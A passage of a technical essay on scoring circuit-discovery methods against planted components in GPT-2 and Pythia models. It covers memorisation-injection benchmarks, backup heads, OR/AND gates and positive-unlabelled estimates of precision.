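| GPT-2 XL | 49.8 / 57.5 / 63.6 | 18.1 / 35.1 / 54.0 | 14.7 / 20.9 / 31.1 | 2.5 / 3.5 / 6.0 | 3.5 / 4.6 / 6.7 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 45.6 / 65.5 / 85.9 | 45.0 / 62.6 / 73.6 | 16.4 / 20.6 / 25.8 | 12.6 / 16.4 / 21.9 | 8.0 / 16.8 / 40.5 |
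| Pythia 6.9B | 28.7 / 40.7 / 55.8 | 39.1 / 52.1 / 64.3 | not run | 19.7 / 23.6 / 28.9 | 21.2 / 31.4 / 50.2 |

With 1% of neurons planted, the budgets are 1%, 2% and 5%:

| Model | Hard Concrete | Slimming | Zero-Out | IG | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 46.6 / 66.8 / 88.0 | 43.1 / 64.6 / 79.9 | 24.0 / 36.8 / 52.7 | 10.3 / 18.1 / 36.3 | 2.5 / 4.4 / 9.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 21.8 / 25.1 / 32.8 | 5.2 / 11.5 / 27.0 | 4.2 / 7.3 / 13.5 | 1.4 / 4.8 / 12.2 | 1.5 / 2.8 / 6.8 |
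| Pythia 2.8B | 33.3 / 48.4 / 70.7 | 33.6 / 47.3 / 59.8 | 10.1 / 14.3 / 20.5 | 6.1 / 10.8 / 21.1 | 3.2 / 5.1 / 21.6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 31.5 / 47.5 / 69.4 | 35.0 / 49.6 / 63.4 | not run | 8.9 / 13.9 / 24.1 | 4.1 / 6.3 / 17.4 |

Nearly all the scores are far above chance. On GPT-2 small with 0.1% planted, Hard Concrete's enrichment at the smallest budget is 512 out of a possible 1,000. At the largest budget, its recall almost doubles, but its enrichment drops to 193 out of a possible 200. A few scores are close to chance, such as IG's 1.4% on GPT-2 XL, where random picking would give 1.0%.

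The two mask methods usually do best. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because these methods learn to switch off many neurons together, while the others assess each neuron separately. The mask methods are also fast. On one sequence in Pythia 6.9B, Slimming took about 12 seconds and Hard Concrete a minute, compared with 43 minutes for IG and eight and a half hours for Zero-Out.

Some of the curves cross, so comparing two methods at only one budget could be misleading. On GPT-2 small with 0.1% planted, Slimming leads Hard Concrete by 11 percentage points at the smallest budget and trails it by one at the largest. On Pythia 2.8B, Activations starts behind IG and ends far ahead.

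Recall also depends on the selection rule. All five methods give higher scores to neurons in the bottom layers, so ranking neurons across the whole model rarely selects any from the upper layers. Selecting the same percentage in every layer avoids this and usually raises recall. For IG on GPT-2 small, it raises recall at the smallest budget from 36% to about 54%, even though the scores are the same.

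With 156 plantings per setting, random variation is a small problem. Chang and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 small with different random neurons and found no significant change for any of the methods they reran. Because every method searches the same planted models, they could also compare methods planting by planting. In the main, layer-by-layer results, Slimming beat IG significantly in all 24 combinations of model, ratio and budget, and Hard Concrete beat IG significantly in 23, after a correction for the number of tests. But all 156 plantings are of one type, a single sentence in random MLP neurons, so these precise results are only weak evidence of how the methods would do on a planted algorithm.

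### The injected neurons are not the whole mechanism

Chang and colleagues write that the injected weights are the only parameters responsible for memorising the new sentence. This is true of storage, since nothing else in the model changed. But a circuit includes everything that carries out the behaviour, and most of what produces the sentence was in the model before the injection.

For example, the model may continue the definition of the Gamma variant with its lineage name, "P.1". An MLP layer at the word "lineage" receives only the vector at that position, so attention heads must first bring in the information that the sentence is about Gamma. Frozen weights then determine how strongly each planted neuron activates, because the training changed only what a neuron writes. Later layers process the result before it becomes a prediction. The host could already predict ordinary English text,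 so the neurons it used to predict "known as" after "also" probably still help.

All these components are unlabelled. Chang and colleagues leave out the embeddings because embeddings are not specific to one sentence, and they did not search the attention heads. These omissions are reasonable for someone who wants to erase a memorised sentence. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026), a later testbed for erasing personal data, still calls the injection a valuable first step. For circuit discovery, however, the answer key is partial. When Hard Concrete selects 37 neurons in GPT-2 small and about 19 of them are planted, the other 18 or so may include neurons that the model uses to produce the sentence.

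### The DEL benchmark

Planted sentences may be easier or harder to find than sentences a model memorised in training. The neurons that store those natural memories are unknown, so Chang and colleagues measured the effect of deletion instead. They collected 105 sequences that GPT-2 XL had memorised, including poems, Bible verses and mailing addresses, and 505 for each of the two Pythia models. They set aside five from each collection for tuning. They ran each method on one sequence, set the neurons it selected to zero, and measured how many tokens of the sequence the model still got right. They also tested the other memorised sequences, because a method could delete the target simply by breaking the model.

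The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy after 0.5% of the neurons were removed. The first number is for the target sequence and the second is for the other memorised sequences.

| Method | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.1 / −4.8 | −53.2 / −10.5 | −57.7 / −14.7 |
| Slimming | −57.8 / −6.4 | −45.1 / −7.0 | −48.7 / −11.3 |
| Zero-Out | −46.1 / −4.8 | −25.9 / −2.5 | not run |
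| IG | −40.8 / −3.4 | −30.3 / −2.1 | −32.3 / −4.9 |
| Activations | −29.5 / −4.7 | −25.5 / −6.1 | −26.8 / −8.1 |
| Random | −0.5 / −0.5 | −0.3 / −0.3 | −0.2 / −0.2 |

The methods rank in broadly the same order as in the main INJ results: the mask methods, then Zero-Out and IG, then Activations. This suggests that recall on planted neurons reflects an ability that also applies to natural memories. But the comparison covers only five methods, and the order changes if harm to other sequences is counted, since IG damages those the least.

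The damage also shows how hard it is to tell which neurons belong to one memory. Removing the neurons for one mailing address made the model forget parts of others, and the methods could not separate the order of the planets from the order of the zodiac signs. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the methods are imprecise or the model stores related sequences in shared neurons. A planted key has the same ambiguity, since a neuron outside it can contribute to the planted sentence and to many others.

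### Components, connections or effects?

So far every planted part has counted equally. Experimenters could instead count connections, or give more weight to parts with larger effects, which can give the same recovered circuit a very different score.

A method that selects edges can look much better when scored by nodes than by edges. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and a selection of 300, under 1% of them, can easily include at least one edge of all 156 nodes. If a node counts as found whenever one of its edges is selected, node recall is 1, although the method may have missed nearly every edge that matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a similar effect in tests of faithfulness. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any component that has at least one selected edge, which can make an incomplete circuit look almost faithful.

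Selecting nodes and scoring by edges has the opposite problem. In their model with a known circuit, Mueller and colleagues count a selected node as selecting all its outgoing edges. Node attribution patching had an area under the ROC curve (explained below) of 0.30, and the version with integrated gradients had 0.62, compared with 0.81 for the best edge method. The node methods probably scored lower because each node brings in many edges that are not in the circuit.

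The best rule is to score recall in the unit that the experimenters planted. If they know only which heads they trained, they can't score edges without first establishing which earlier components each head reads from.

If many components tie at the cutoff, recall on planted parts also depends on how the ties are broken. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, extracted circuits from two versions of a model that predicts steps in formal proofs, one with ordinary weights and one with 75% of its weights set to zero. The two circuits shared few groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than a random baseline. Their lists of the top ten attention heads overlapped much more, but that overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties at random. A fixed rule, such as taking the lowest-numbered head first, tends to pick the same heads in both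 models regardless of what those heads do. Averaging recall over random tie-breaks removes the dependence on such a rule.

Recall also counts every part equally, regardless of how much each one matters. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found IOI circuit, and its faithfulness was 0%. For subject-verb agreement, they compared circuits of about 250 edges. EAP's circuit overlapped more with the activation patching circuit than EAP-IG's did, but it reproduced the behaviour poorly. They think it lacked one crucial edge, from the input to the first MLP layer.

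Weighted recall deals with this by dividing the total effect of the planted parts in *S* by the total effect of all planted parts. If the two parts missed in the running example account for 60% of the total effect, the weighted recall is 0.4 instead of 0.8. But if experimenters get the weights by ablating one part at a time, a part with a backup gets almost no weight, and the scoring becomes circular, as with a key made by activation patching. It seems best to report the plain count first and the weighted version beside it.

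### Area under the ROC curve

Scoring the whole ranking with a single number avoids having to choose a budget. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the cutoff loosens, and the area under it (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive ranks above a randomly chosen negative. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking averages 0.5.

With a partial key there are no known negatives, so researchers may use the unlabelled components in their place. The result is the probability that a planted part outranks an unlabelled component. Let α be the share of unlabelled components that belong to the circuit. If the unlabelled component is one of these, and the method finds them as easy to detect as the planted parts, then the planted part wins half the time. Otherwise it wins with the true probability. Hence

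measured AUC = α/2 + (1 − α) × true AUC

*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* proves this relation and solves it for the true AUC:

true AUC = (measured AUC − α/2) / (1 − α)

Suppose that 16 of the 146 unlabelled components in the example belong to the circuit, so α is 0.11. A method with a true AUC of 0.90 would then have a measured AUC of 0.86, and a perfect method would reach only 0.95. Any method that is better than random looks worse than it is. But α is the same for all methods on one planted model, so their order doesn't change and they can be compared without knowing α. These results assume that the planted parts are like a random sample of the circuit. If they are easier to find than the other parts, the measured AUC can be too high.

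The AUC still depends on which cutoffs are used to draw the curve. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) uses circuits of ten fixed sizes for the curves in its main results. When the study used every available cutoff instead, ACDC moved into first place by median score, and another method fell below the study's own method.

A larger concern is that the AUC depends on the whole ranking, while someone looking for a circuit examines only the top. Suppose a method has an AUC of 0.99 on GPT-2 small with 37 planted neurons. On average, 1% of the 36,827 other neurons, or about 368, rank above a planted one. That is about ten times the number planted, so the top 37 might contain few or no planted neurons.

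Chemists have argued about the same problem. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* defends the AUC because it uses all the data, is less affected by active compounds wrongly counted as inactive, and agrees well with measures of the top of the list when averaged over many targets. That defence requires many plantings, and with only a few, recall at budgets close to |*K*| is easier to interpret.

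## When is a missed planted part really an error?

In the running example, the method misses two of the ten planted parts, and recall counts both as mistakes. That is fair only if the trained model depends on those parts for the test prompts. Training may have left one of them idle, or the model may have another way of getting the same answer, so a circuit without the missed part still works.

### Trained, used or required

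A component can be in the answer key on the strength of three different claims:

- The experimenters trained it to do the job.
- The finished model uses it to produce the behaviour.
- The behaviour fails without it.

The training record shows that the experimenters trained the component, but not that the model uses it. The INJ benchmark, which tests for stored text rather than circuits, trains only the output weights of its planted neurons, so the training doesn't change how strongly they activate. A planted neuron that barely activates on the sentence it was trained on therefore contributes almost nothing to the model's output. Chang and colleagues picked their neurons at random, so their answer keys probably include some like this. A method that correctly leaves these neurons out will still get a lower recall score.

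One can test whether the model uses a component by replacing its output while holding any later components that might compensate at their normal values. Replacing the output and letting everything else react tests whether the behaviour fails without the component. In planted models, one can also restore a component's weights to their values from before the planting, which isn't possible with natural circuits. This removes only what the training added, whereas ablation also removes whatever the component was already doing on ordinary text.

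Circuit discovery results hold only for the prompts tested. If someone plants an addition algorithm in which one component handles carrying, that component isn't needed for 12 + 34, which has no carry. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, looked for such differences between prompts in four common tasks. They wrote variants of each task, such as IOI with two or three people, extracted a circuit for each variant, and tested it on the others. Only 43 of the 136 pairs of variants had circuits that each worked on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 pairs neither did. These circuits contained only the top 5% of edges, so some of the failures may come from the cutoff rather than from a different mechanism.

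Whether a planted part shows an effect also depends on the contrasting prompt. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), swapping activations between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that deal with the person. It doesn't find the ones that establish that the answer is a country, because those do the same thing on both prompts. A planted part that shows no effect on one pair of prompts may therefore still be essential.

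### When either of two components is enough

Suppose components A and B both feed into the output, and the logit difference is 3 when the behaviour works and 0 when it fails. Either component is enough in an OR gate, but an AND gate requires both.

| Components left on | Logit difference, OR gate | Logit difference, AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 3 |
| A only | 3 | 0 |
| B only | 3 | 0 |
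| Neither | 0 | 0 |

In the OR gate, ablating A or B alone has no effect, so someone who tests one component at a time will conclude that neither matters. But ablating both destroys the behaviour. In the AND gate, ablating A, B or both has an effect of 3. Adding up the separate effects gives 0 for the OR gate and 6 for the AND gate, but the true joint effect is 3 in both.

One can also run the test in reverse, starting with both components off and restoring one at a time. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and the usual direction noising. Restoring either component of the OR gate brings the behaviour back, so denoising reveals the OR gate, which noising misses. Restoring one component of the AND gate does nothing, so only noising reveals that gate.

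The difference has a direct effect on recall, because most discovery methods use noising. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, work out what each type of method does with the two gates. All of them recover both branches of an AND gate. On an OR gate they differ:

- Gradient methods such as EAP score each edge with everything else intact, so they find neither branch.
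- ACDC removes the first branch it tests, because nothing changes. The other branch is now essential, so ACDC keeps it. The search order decides which one survives.
- Learned masks also tend to keep one branch, since a second adds size without improving faithfulness. Which one depends on the mask's starting values.

On a planted OR pair, then, EAP would have a recall of 0 and ACDC a recall of 0.5, even if both worked as designed. Chen, Zhu and colleagues suggest running noising and denoising together. In GPT-2 small, removing the combined circuits did more damage than removing ordinary circuits of the same size, and both kinds reproduced the behaviour about equally well.

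Experimenters can look for OR gates among the planted parts by ablating them in groups. Ten parts form 1,023 possible groups, which is manageable on a small model. The 37 or so neurons in one of the smaller INJ plantings form about 137 billion, so experimenters could test only the whole set, the single neurons and the 666 pairs. It is best to start with the whole set, because if the behaviour survives the loss of every planted part, the host has another route outside *K* and no planted part is strictly required.

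### Backups in GPT-2

A real backup usually replaces only part of what the model has lost. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an earlier estimate of about 70%, which would leave about 30% of the original component's effect visible. Wang and colleagues found that ablating all the Name Mover heads in the IOI circuit does little damage. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating them together with the eight backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

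Gong and colleagues prove that any score that examines components one at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their method measures each candidate's ablation effect with the Name Movers in place and again with them removed, then ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. It separated the eight backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUC fell to 0.40, so the growth depends on which heads are missing. The method requires someone to specify which components to remove first, which is a drawback in a natural circuit but not in a planted one, where the experimenters have a list of the planted components.

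*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) borrows a different approach from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it anyway, so by the usual test her throw made no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, which philosophers call a witness, then the bottle survives without Suzy's throw.

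In a transformer, the witnesses are later components that the experimenter pins to their normal values so that they cannot compensate. Let *a* be the normal prompt, *a*′ the contrasting prompt and *Y* the logit difference. The effect of a set of components *M*, with witnesses *W*, is

*Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*), *W*(*a*)) − *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′), *W*(*a*))

In both terms, the model runs on the normal prompt and the witnesses keep their normal values. Only *M* changes, from its value on the normal prompt to its value on the contrasting one. Nobody knows in advance which components to pin, so Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues average over many choices. For each choice, they patch some components, pin some of the later ones and let the rest recompute.

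On IOI, pinning reverses the ranking of the backup heads and the primary Name Movers. Scored alone, the backup heads had an effect of 0.74 and the primaries 0.14. Scored with witnesses, the primaries had an effect of 1.16 and the backup heads 0.60.

Both rankings are correct. The figure of 0.14 shows that the model performs almost as well without the primaries, and the figure of 1.16 shows that it uses them when it runs normally. If the Name Movers were planted parts, a method that missed them would miss components that the model uses but hardly needs.

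Pinning is less reliable for finding circuits. When *Slaying the Hydra* uses these scores to discover circuits, pinning every eligible witness makes the circuits worse on all three of the paper's measures in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, it improves one measure and worsens two.

One of those measures is faithfulness. The other two, kill and net, are useful for checking an answer key. Kill is the damage from patching the circuit, as a share of the damage from patching every candidate component:

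kill = (drop in *Y* when the circuit is patched) ÷ (drop in *Y* when all candidates are patched)

Here nothing is pinned, so backups are free to act. A kill of 1 means that removing the circuit hurts the behaviour as much as removing everything. Net subtracts the harm to other tasks:

net = kill on the target task, capped at 1 − average kill of the same components on other tasks

If patching improves another task, that task counts as zero. Kill and net can disagree badly. On Qwen3-1.7B, one version of EAP-IG matched the strongest methods on kill in four of five tasks, but its net was negative in three, meaning that patching its top heads harmed the other tasks more than the target.

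Experimenters could compute both numbers for the planted parts before scoring any method. A low kill would mean that the host does not need them. A high kill with a low net would mean that some of them also do general work. For instance, ablating the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small would damage almost any behaviour, so the damage would be poor evidence that the layer has a special role in any of them.

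### Effects that depend on other components

The two gates are extreme cases of something more general, which Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call interaction. They show that the effect of a component under noising has two parts:

noising effect = pure effect + interaction

Denoising measures the pure effect, which is the gain from restoring the component while the rest of the model processes the contrasting prompt. The interaction is the noising effect minus the pure effect, and it reflects how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. In the OR gate above, each component has a pure effect of 3 and an interaction of −3, which add up to 0. In the AND gate, the pure effect is 0 and the interaction is 3.

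Both patterns occur in GPT-2 small. The Name Mover head with the largest pure effect, head 9 in layer 9, has a pure effect of 2.58 and an interaction of −2.28. Noising therefore gives it a score of only 0.29, and it falls from first place to twelfth among the model's 144 heads. The nine Duplicate Token, Previous Token and Induction heads have pure effects close to zero and contribute almost entirely through interaction. Their output indicates that a name has appeared before, which helps only if later heads have the right names to work with. All nine rank in the top 26 under noising, but only one does under denoising.

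Whether these heads are found can depend on the contrasting prompt. The figures above come from contrasting prompts in which no name repeats. If the contrasting prompt instead swaps the two names, the interactions nearly vanish, and noising ranks all four Induction heads outside the top 26. A planted part with a similar role could therefore be easy to find in one experiment and excusable to miss in another, even with the same model.

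Group ablations also show that the backup heads work in different ways. Three of the eight have about the same effect with or without the Name Movers, so they work alongside them rather than only when they fail. Another has an effect of 0.05 in the intact model and 0.31 once the Name Movers are removed. Ablating yet another lowers the logit difference by 0.24 when the Name Movers are also ablated but raises it by 0.36 in the intact model, a reversal that tests of single components could not have predicted.

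Even ablating a whole circuit can be misleading. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. Dividing the first drop by the second, the circuit's kill would be about 1.3. Once the circuit is gone, the remaining heads push towards the wrong name, so some of the damage comes from their interference rather than from the loss of the circuit.

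Benchmarks with complete answer keys mostly avoid these problems, which makes them easier than real models. Of 129 compiled Tracr programs in the InterpBench repository, 99 had almost no interaction for any component or input pair. Planting a mechanism in a pretrained model is a more realistic test, but experimenters must do more work before they can call a miss an error.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

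If a method's circuit lacks several planted parts but still reproduces the behaviour, it may be a valid alternative. Several studies from 2026 suggest that alternatives are common.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for IOI circuits, penalizing the reuse of edges from a circuit they had already found. They obtained two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, with only 96 in common, compared with about 46 expected by chance. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit chose the right name on every test prompt.

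The two circuits are less clearly independent mechanisms. Removing the smaller one from the model leaves about 93% of the larger one's edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, roughly chance. Either the 96 shared edges matter a great deal, or the rest of the model outweighs the effect of the larger circuit's remaining edges.

Chen, Jin and colleagues also found a circuit of only three edges that gets 86.7% of prompts right. It runs from the input to the first MLP layer, then to head 7 in layer 10, then to the output. That head is one of the Negative Name Movers, which normally make the right answer *less* likely. A plausible explanation is that, with its query and key inputs set to zero, the head attends evenly to the whole prompt and makes each name less likely every time it appears. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so "John" is reduced more and the model answers "Mary". If that is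 right, the circuit can do the task when everything else is off, but the intact model does it differently, so a circuit can be sufficient without being a real alternative to the planted one.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a milder kind of variation. The study used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using prompts with rarer or more common words. In the largest model, two circuits from fresh samples of the same kind of prompt shared on average only 38.5% of their combined edges. But circuits from one kind of prompt mostly worked on the others, and in all but the smallest model, the edges that appeared under most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Edges that appeared under only one condition achieved nothing by themselves. The study concludes that ACDC draws from a family of interchangeable circuits. If so, experimenters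 who repeat a run with new prompts should also count how often the method finds each planted part. A part that it never finds is a more serious miss than one it finds in only some runs.

Circuits that look like alternatives are sometimes two pieces of one circuit. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) studied Mamba-2, a language model that carries a running state from token to token instead of attending to earlier ones. The paper used two methods to select heads that respond strongly to the start of a text. In the larger model, these methods gave two sets of 254 heads with only 13 in common. Ablating either set harmed predictions far more than ablating random heads.

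This differs from an OR gate, where losing one branch does no harm. If removing either set of heads makes the model perform worse, both sets contribute, and a method that returns only one has missed something. To check that the shared heads did not cause all of the damage, Jiang and Zhang ablated only the heads unique to each set. In all four comparisons, ablating at least one of these remainders still did more damage than ablating random heads, but which one depended on the model's size and the kind of token it had to predict.

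The same check works for planted parts. In the running example, one would ablate the two missed parts and leave the 30 recovered components intact. If the behaviour breaks, the misses are errors. If it survives, the recovered components and the rest of the model can together produce the behaviour without the missed parts.

### Should a valid alternative lose recall?

Chen, Jin and colleagues object to benchmarks that compare every circuit with a single predefined one, because the model may contain several valid circuits. Their view has good support when the aim is simply a small circuit that works. Chen, Zhu and colleagues prove that the smallest fully faithful circuit contains every branch of each AND gate but only one branch of each OR gate. A benchmark that rewards small, faithful circuits and also requires full recall on OR gates therefore has incompatible criteria. In the IOI test by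 Seth and colleagues, IBCircuit found five of the 15 listed heads and EAP-IG found nine, but their circuits scored almost the same on faithfulness, 0.71 and 0.70.

The case for counting a missed planted part against recall is strongest when someone wants to remove or monitor a behaviour. If a backdoor has two routes and a method finds only one, ablating that route leaves the backdoor working. The circuit would be a faithful account of one way the model can produce the behaviour, but it would give the user a false sense of security. The three-edge IOI circuit is another reason for caution, since an alternative circuit may pass a lenient test even if the intact model never uses it.

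It seems right by default to lower a method's recall score when it misses a planted part that the model uses, because the experimenters put that part there and a method meant to find the circuit should find it. The experimenters can also report the reason for each miss alongside the total. *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to search for circuits, separately checks whether a circuit contains the known components, whether the behaviour depends on that circuit, and whether a random circuit of the same size would do as well.

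Suppose one of the two missed parts in the running example is idle and the other forms an OR gate with a part that the method recovered. Plain recall is 8/10. Removing the idle part, which should not have been in the key, raises recall to 8/9, or 0.89. Also counting the OR gate as a single item, which the method finds by recovering either branch, raises it to 8/8. The 0.89 figure suits someone who wants every route, while 1 suits someone who wants one working circuit. Plain recall should still be reported alongside these figures, because corrections based on ablation are circular too. Experimenters should choose the corrections before they run any discovery method, since afterwards it is easy to find reasons why a favourite method's misses don't count.

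## Why can precision not be computed, and what can be said about it?

In the running example, precision depends on how many of the 22 unlabelled components in *S* belong to the circuit. It ranges from 8/30 (about 0.27) if none of them do to 1 if all of them do.

So the planted parts give only a lower bound:

precision ≥ |*S* ∩ *K*| / |*S*|

The right-hand side is the planted share of the selection. It is a poor substitute for precision because the size of the key limits it. In the INJ benchmark, which tests for stored text rather than circuits, Hard Concrete's planted share on GPT-2 small falls from 51% to 19% when its budget grows fivefold, although its recall nearly doubles. Ramola, Jain and Radivojac (2019), in *Estimating classification accuracy in positive-unlabeled learning*, warn that performance estimates from positive-unlabeled data can be "wildly inaccurate", depending on the fraction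 of positives.

A limit on the size of the circuit lowers the upper bound on precision. The method missed two planted parts, which are in *T* but not in *S*, so *S* contains at most |*T*| − 2 circuit components. Precision is therefore at most 23/30 (0.77) if the circuit has 25 components, and at most 13/30 (0.43) if it has 15. Once |*T*| reaches 32, the limit has no effect, because all 30 components of *S* could belong to the circuit.

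These bounds hold however the experimenters chose the planted parts, but they are wide, and counting the same components more carefully cannot narrow them. Giving a single number for precision requires an assumption about how *K* relates to the rest of *T*.

### Treating the planted parts as a random sample

*Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys methods for positive-unlabelled data, a field called PU learning. Most of these methods assume that the labelled positives are "selected completely at random" (SCAR), meaning that every positive has the same probability of being labelled.

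For a planted circuit, the selected-at-random assumption says that every component of *T* was equally likely to end up in *K*. This may well be false, but it is worth seeing what would follow if it were true. *K* would then be a random sample of *T*, and the share of *K* that a method finds would estimate the share of *T* that it finds, much as a poll estimates an election result:

|*S* ∩ *K*| / |*K*| ≈ |*S* ∩ *T*| / |*T*|

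Precision follows by multiplying and dividing by |*T*|:

precision = |*S* ∩ *T*| / |*S*| = (|*S* ∩ *T*| / |*T*|) × (|*T*| / |*S*|) = recall × |*T*| / |*S*|

If recall is 0.8 and the true circuit has 25 components, the estimated precision is 0.8 × 25/30, or 0.67. About 20 components would then be correct, made up of the eight planted ones and 12 of the 22 unlabelled ones. If the true circuit has 15 components, the estimate is 0.8 × 15/30, or 0.40.

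| Size of the circuit | Possible precision without the assumption | Estimate with the assumption | 95% interval with the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.27 to 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.43 |
| 25 | 0.27 to 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.43 to 0.77 |
| 37 | 0.27 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.63 to 1 |

The intervals come from the hypergeometric distribution and account only for chance in which circuit components ended up in *K*. They would be wider if a method tended to find or miss several planted parts together. Even so, the largest difference in the table is between its rows, because the precision depends more on the size of the circuit than on anything the experimenters measured.

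The recall part of the argument has held up in at least one test in another field. *SynCoTrain* (2024) predicts which crystals a laboratory could make, a problem with known successes but no reliable list of failures. To check its scoring, the study built a similar task with every label known, then hid most of the labels. Recall on the labelled positives overestimated recall on all positives at first, but later came close to it.

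### False-positive rates and ROC curves

*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* derives the same relation in terms of proportions. Let α again be the share of the unlabelled components that belong to the circuit, and *u* the share of them that the method selects. Then

precision = α × recall / *u*

false-positive rate = (*u* − α × recall) / (1 − α)

These formulas cover only the unlabelled components. With a circuit of 25, α is 15/146 and *u* is 22/146, so the first formula gives a precision of 12/22, or 0.55, among those components. Adding the eight planted hits to the numerator and denominator gives 20/30, the 0.67 from before.

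The false-positive rate is much less sensitive than precision to the size of the circuit. It is 0.08 if the circuit has 25 components, 0.13 if it has 15, and 0.15 if we treat every unlabelled component as wrong. The corresponding precisions are 0.67, 0.40 and 0.27. A bad guess of |*T*| therefore moves the ROC curve only slightly but moves the precision-recall curve a lot. The study found the same pattern on 12 ordinary data sets, where leaving out the correction caused much larger errors in the area under the precision-recall curve than in the AUC.

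Claesen and colleagues prove bounds for the whole curve. They use the known positives to build a confidence band for recall at every cutoff, then combine it with an assumed share of hidden positives to find the lowest and highest possible false-positive rate at each cutoff. If a ranking is better than random, guessing too small a share gives a lower bound on performance, and guessing too large a share gives an upper bound. Treating all unlabelled cases as negative means guessing a share of zero. On a data set with 1,000 labelled positives and 39,000 unlabelled cases, the bounds stayed close to the true curves, but they were wider for precision, particularly at low recall. The bands would be far wider with only ten planted parts.

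Claesen and colleagues also report that the order of two models by AUC can change with the assumed share of hidden positives, which seems to be wrong. In their example, the models score 72.5% and 73.2% if the share is zero, and 75.5% and 74.7% if it is 10%. But the AUC formula in *Recovering True Classifier Performance* gives 75.0% and 75.8% at 10%, so the order stays the same. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) also prove in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* that a higher expected AUC against unlabelled data implies a higher true AUC. The reversal may come from how Claesen and colleagues assign hidden positives to places in a finite ranking.

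### The size of the circuit has to come from outside

The counts in the running example are compatible with both a circuit of 15 components and one of 25. Under the selected-at-random assumption, a small key can mean that the circuit is small or that the experimenters planted only a small part of it. Bekker and Davis say that the share of positives, called the class prior, cannot be identified from such data without further assumptions.

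*Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives a short proof that translates to circuits roughly as follows. Suppose the circuit has 15 hidden components. Now suppose instead that ten of these are outside the circuit but get exactly the scores that circuit components get. Every observable number stays the same, yet |*T*| falls from 25 to 15. An estimator can therefore work only if something rules out components that are outside the circuit but score as if they were in it.

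The data do give an upper limit. Precision cannot exceed 1, so recall × |*T*| / |*S*| cannot either, and hence

|*T*| ≤ |*S*| / recall

In the example, the limit on the circuit's size is 30/0.8, or 37.5 components. This limit can't be used to estimate precision, because putting it into the precision formula gives recall × (|*S*| / recall) / |*S*|, which is always 1. False alarms make *S* larger, which raises the limit, so the result is 1 however many false alarms there are.

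Garg and colleagues' estimator, Best Bin Estimation, improves on this by looking for the cutoff that gives the lowest upper limit on the circuit's size. Suppose the top 12 components in the ranking include six of the ten planted parts. Recall there is 0.6, so the circuit has at most 12/0.6, or 20, components. If all 12 belong to the circuit, 20 is the right answer apart from sampling error. If four of them are false alarms, the right answer is 8/0.6, or about 13. The estimator therefore assumes that some group at the top of the ranking is almost free of false alarms. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses it to estimate its class prior.

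Ten planted parts are too few for this estimate. If a perfect ranking of a 25-component circuit has the planted parts scattered at random among the top 25, there is a 40% chance that the top component is planted. When it is, the lowest limit is 1/0.1, or 10, and the estimate is that the circuit contains only the planted parts. Garg and colleagues guard against this by adding a penalty for small groups, but their guarantee also requires enough data. At 95% confidence and with ten known positives, it applies only if the clean group at the top contains at least 88% of all positives. In the running example, where the limit of 37.5 allows for 27.5 hidden components, their error formula gives a margin of about 16 in either direction, even counting only the uncertainty from having ten planted parts.

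Other estimators compare whole distributions of scores. One kind scales the distribution for the known positives to best fit the distribution for all examples, and takes the scale factor as the class prior. Bekker and Davis explain that this overestimates the prior if positives and negatives get similar scores, which in a circuit experiment would make every method look more precise than it is. The survey describes penalties that stop the scaled distribution from rising above the distribution for all examples. *Class-prior Estimation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, 2016) also addresses how to estimate the prior.

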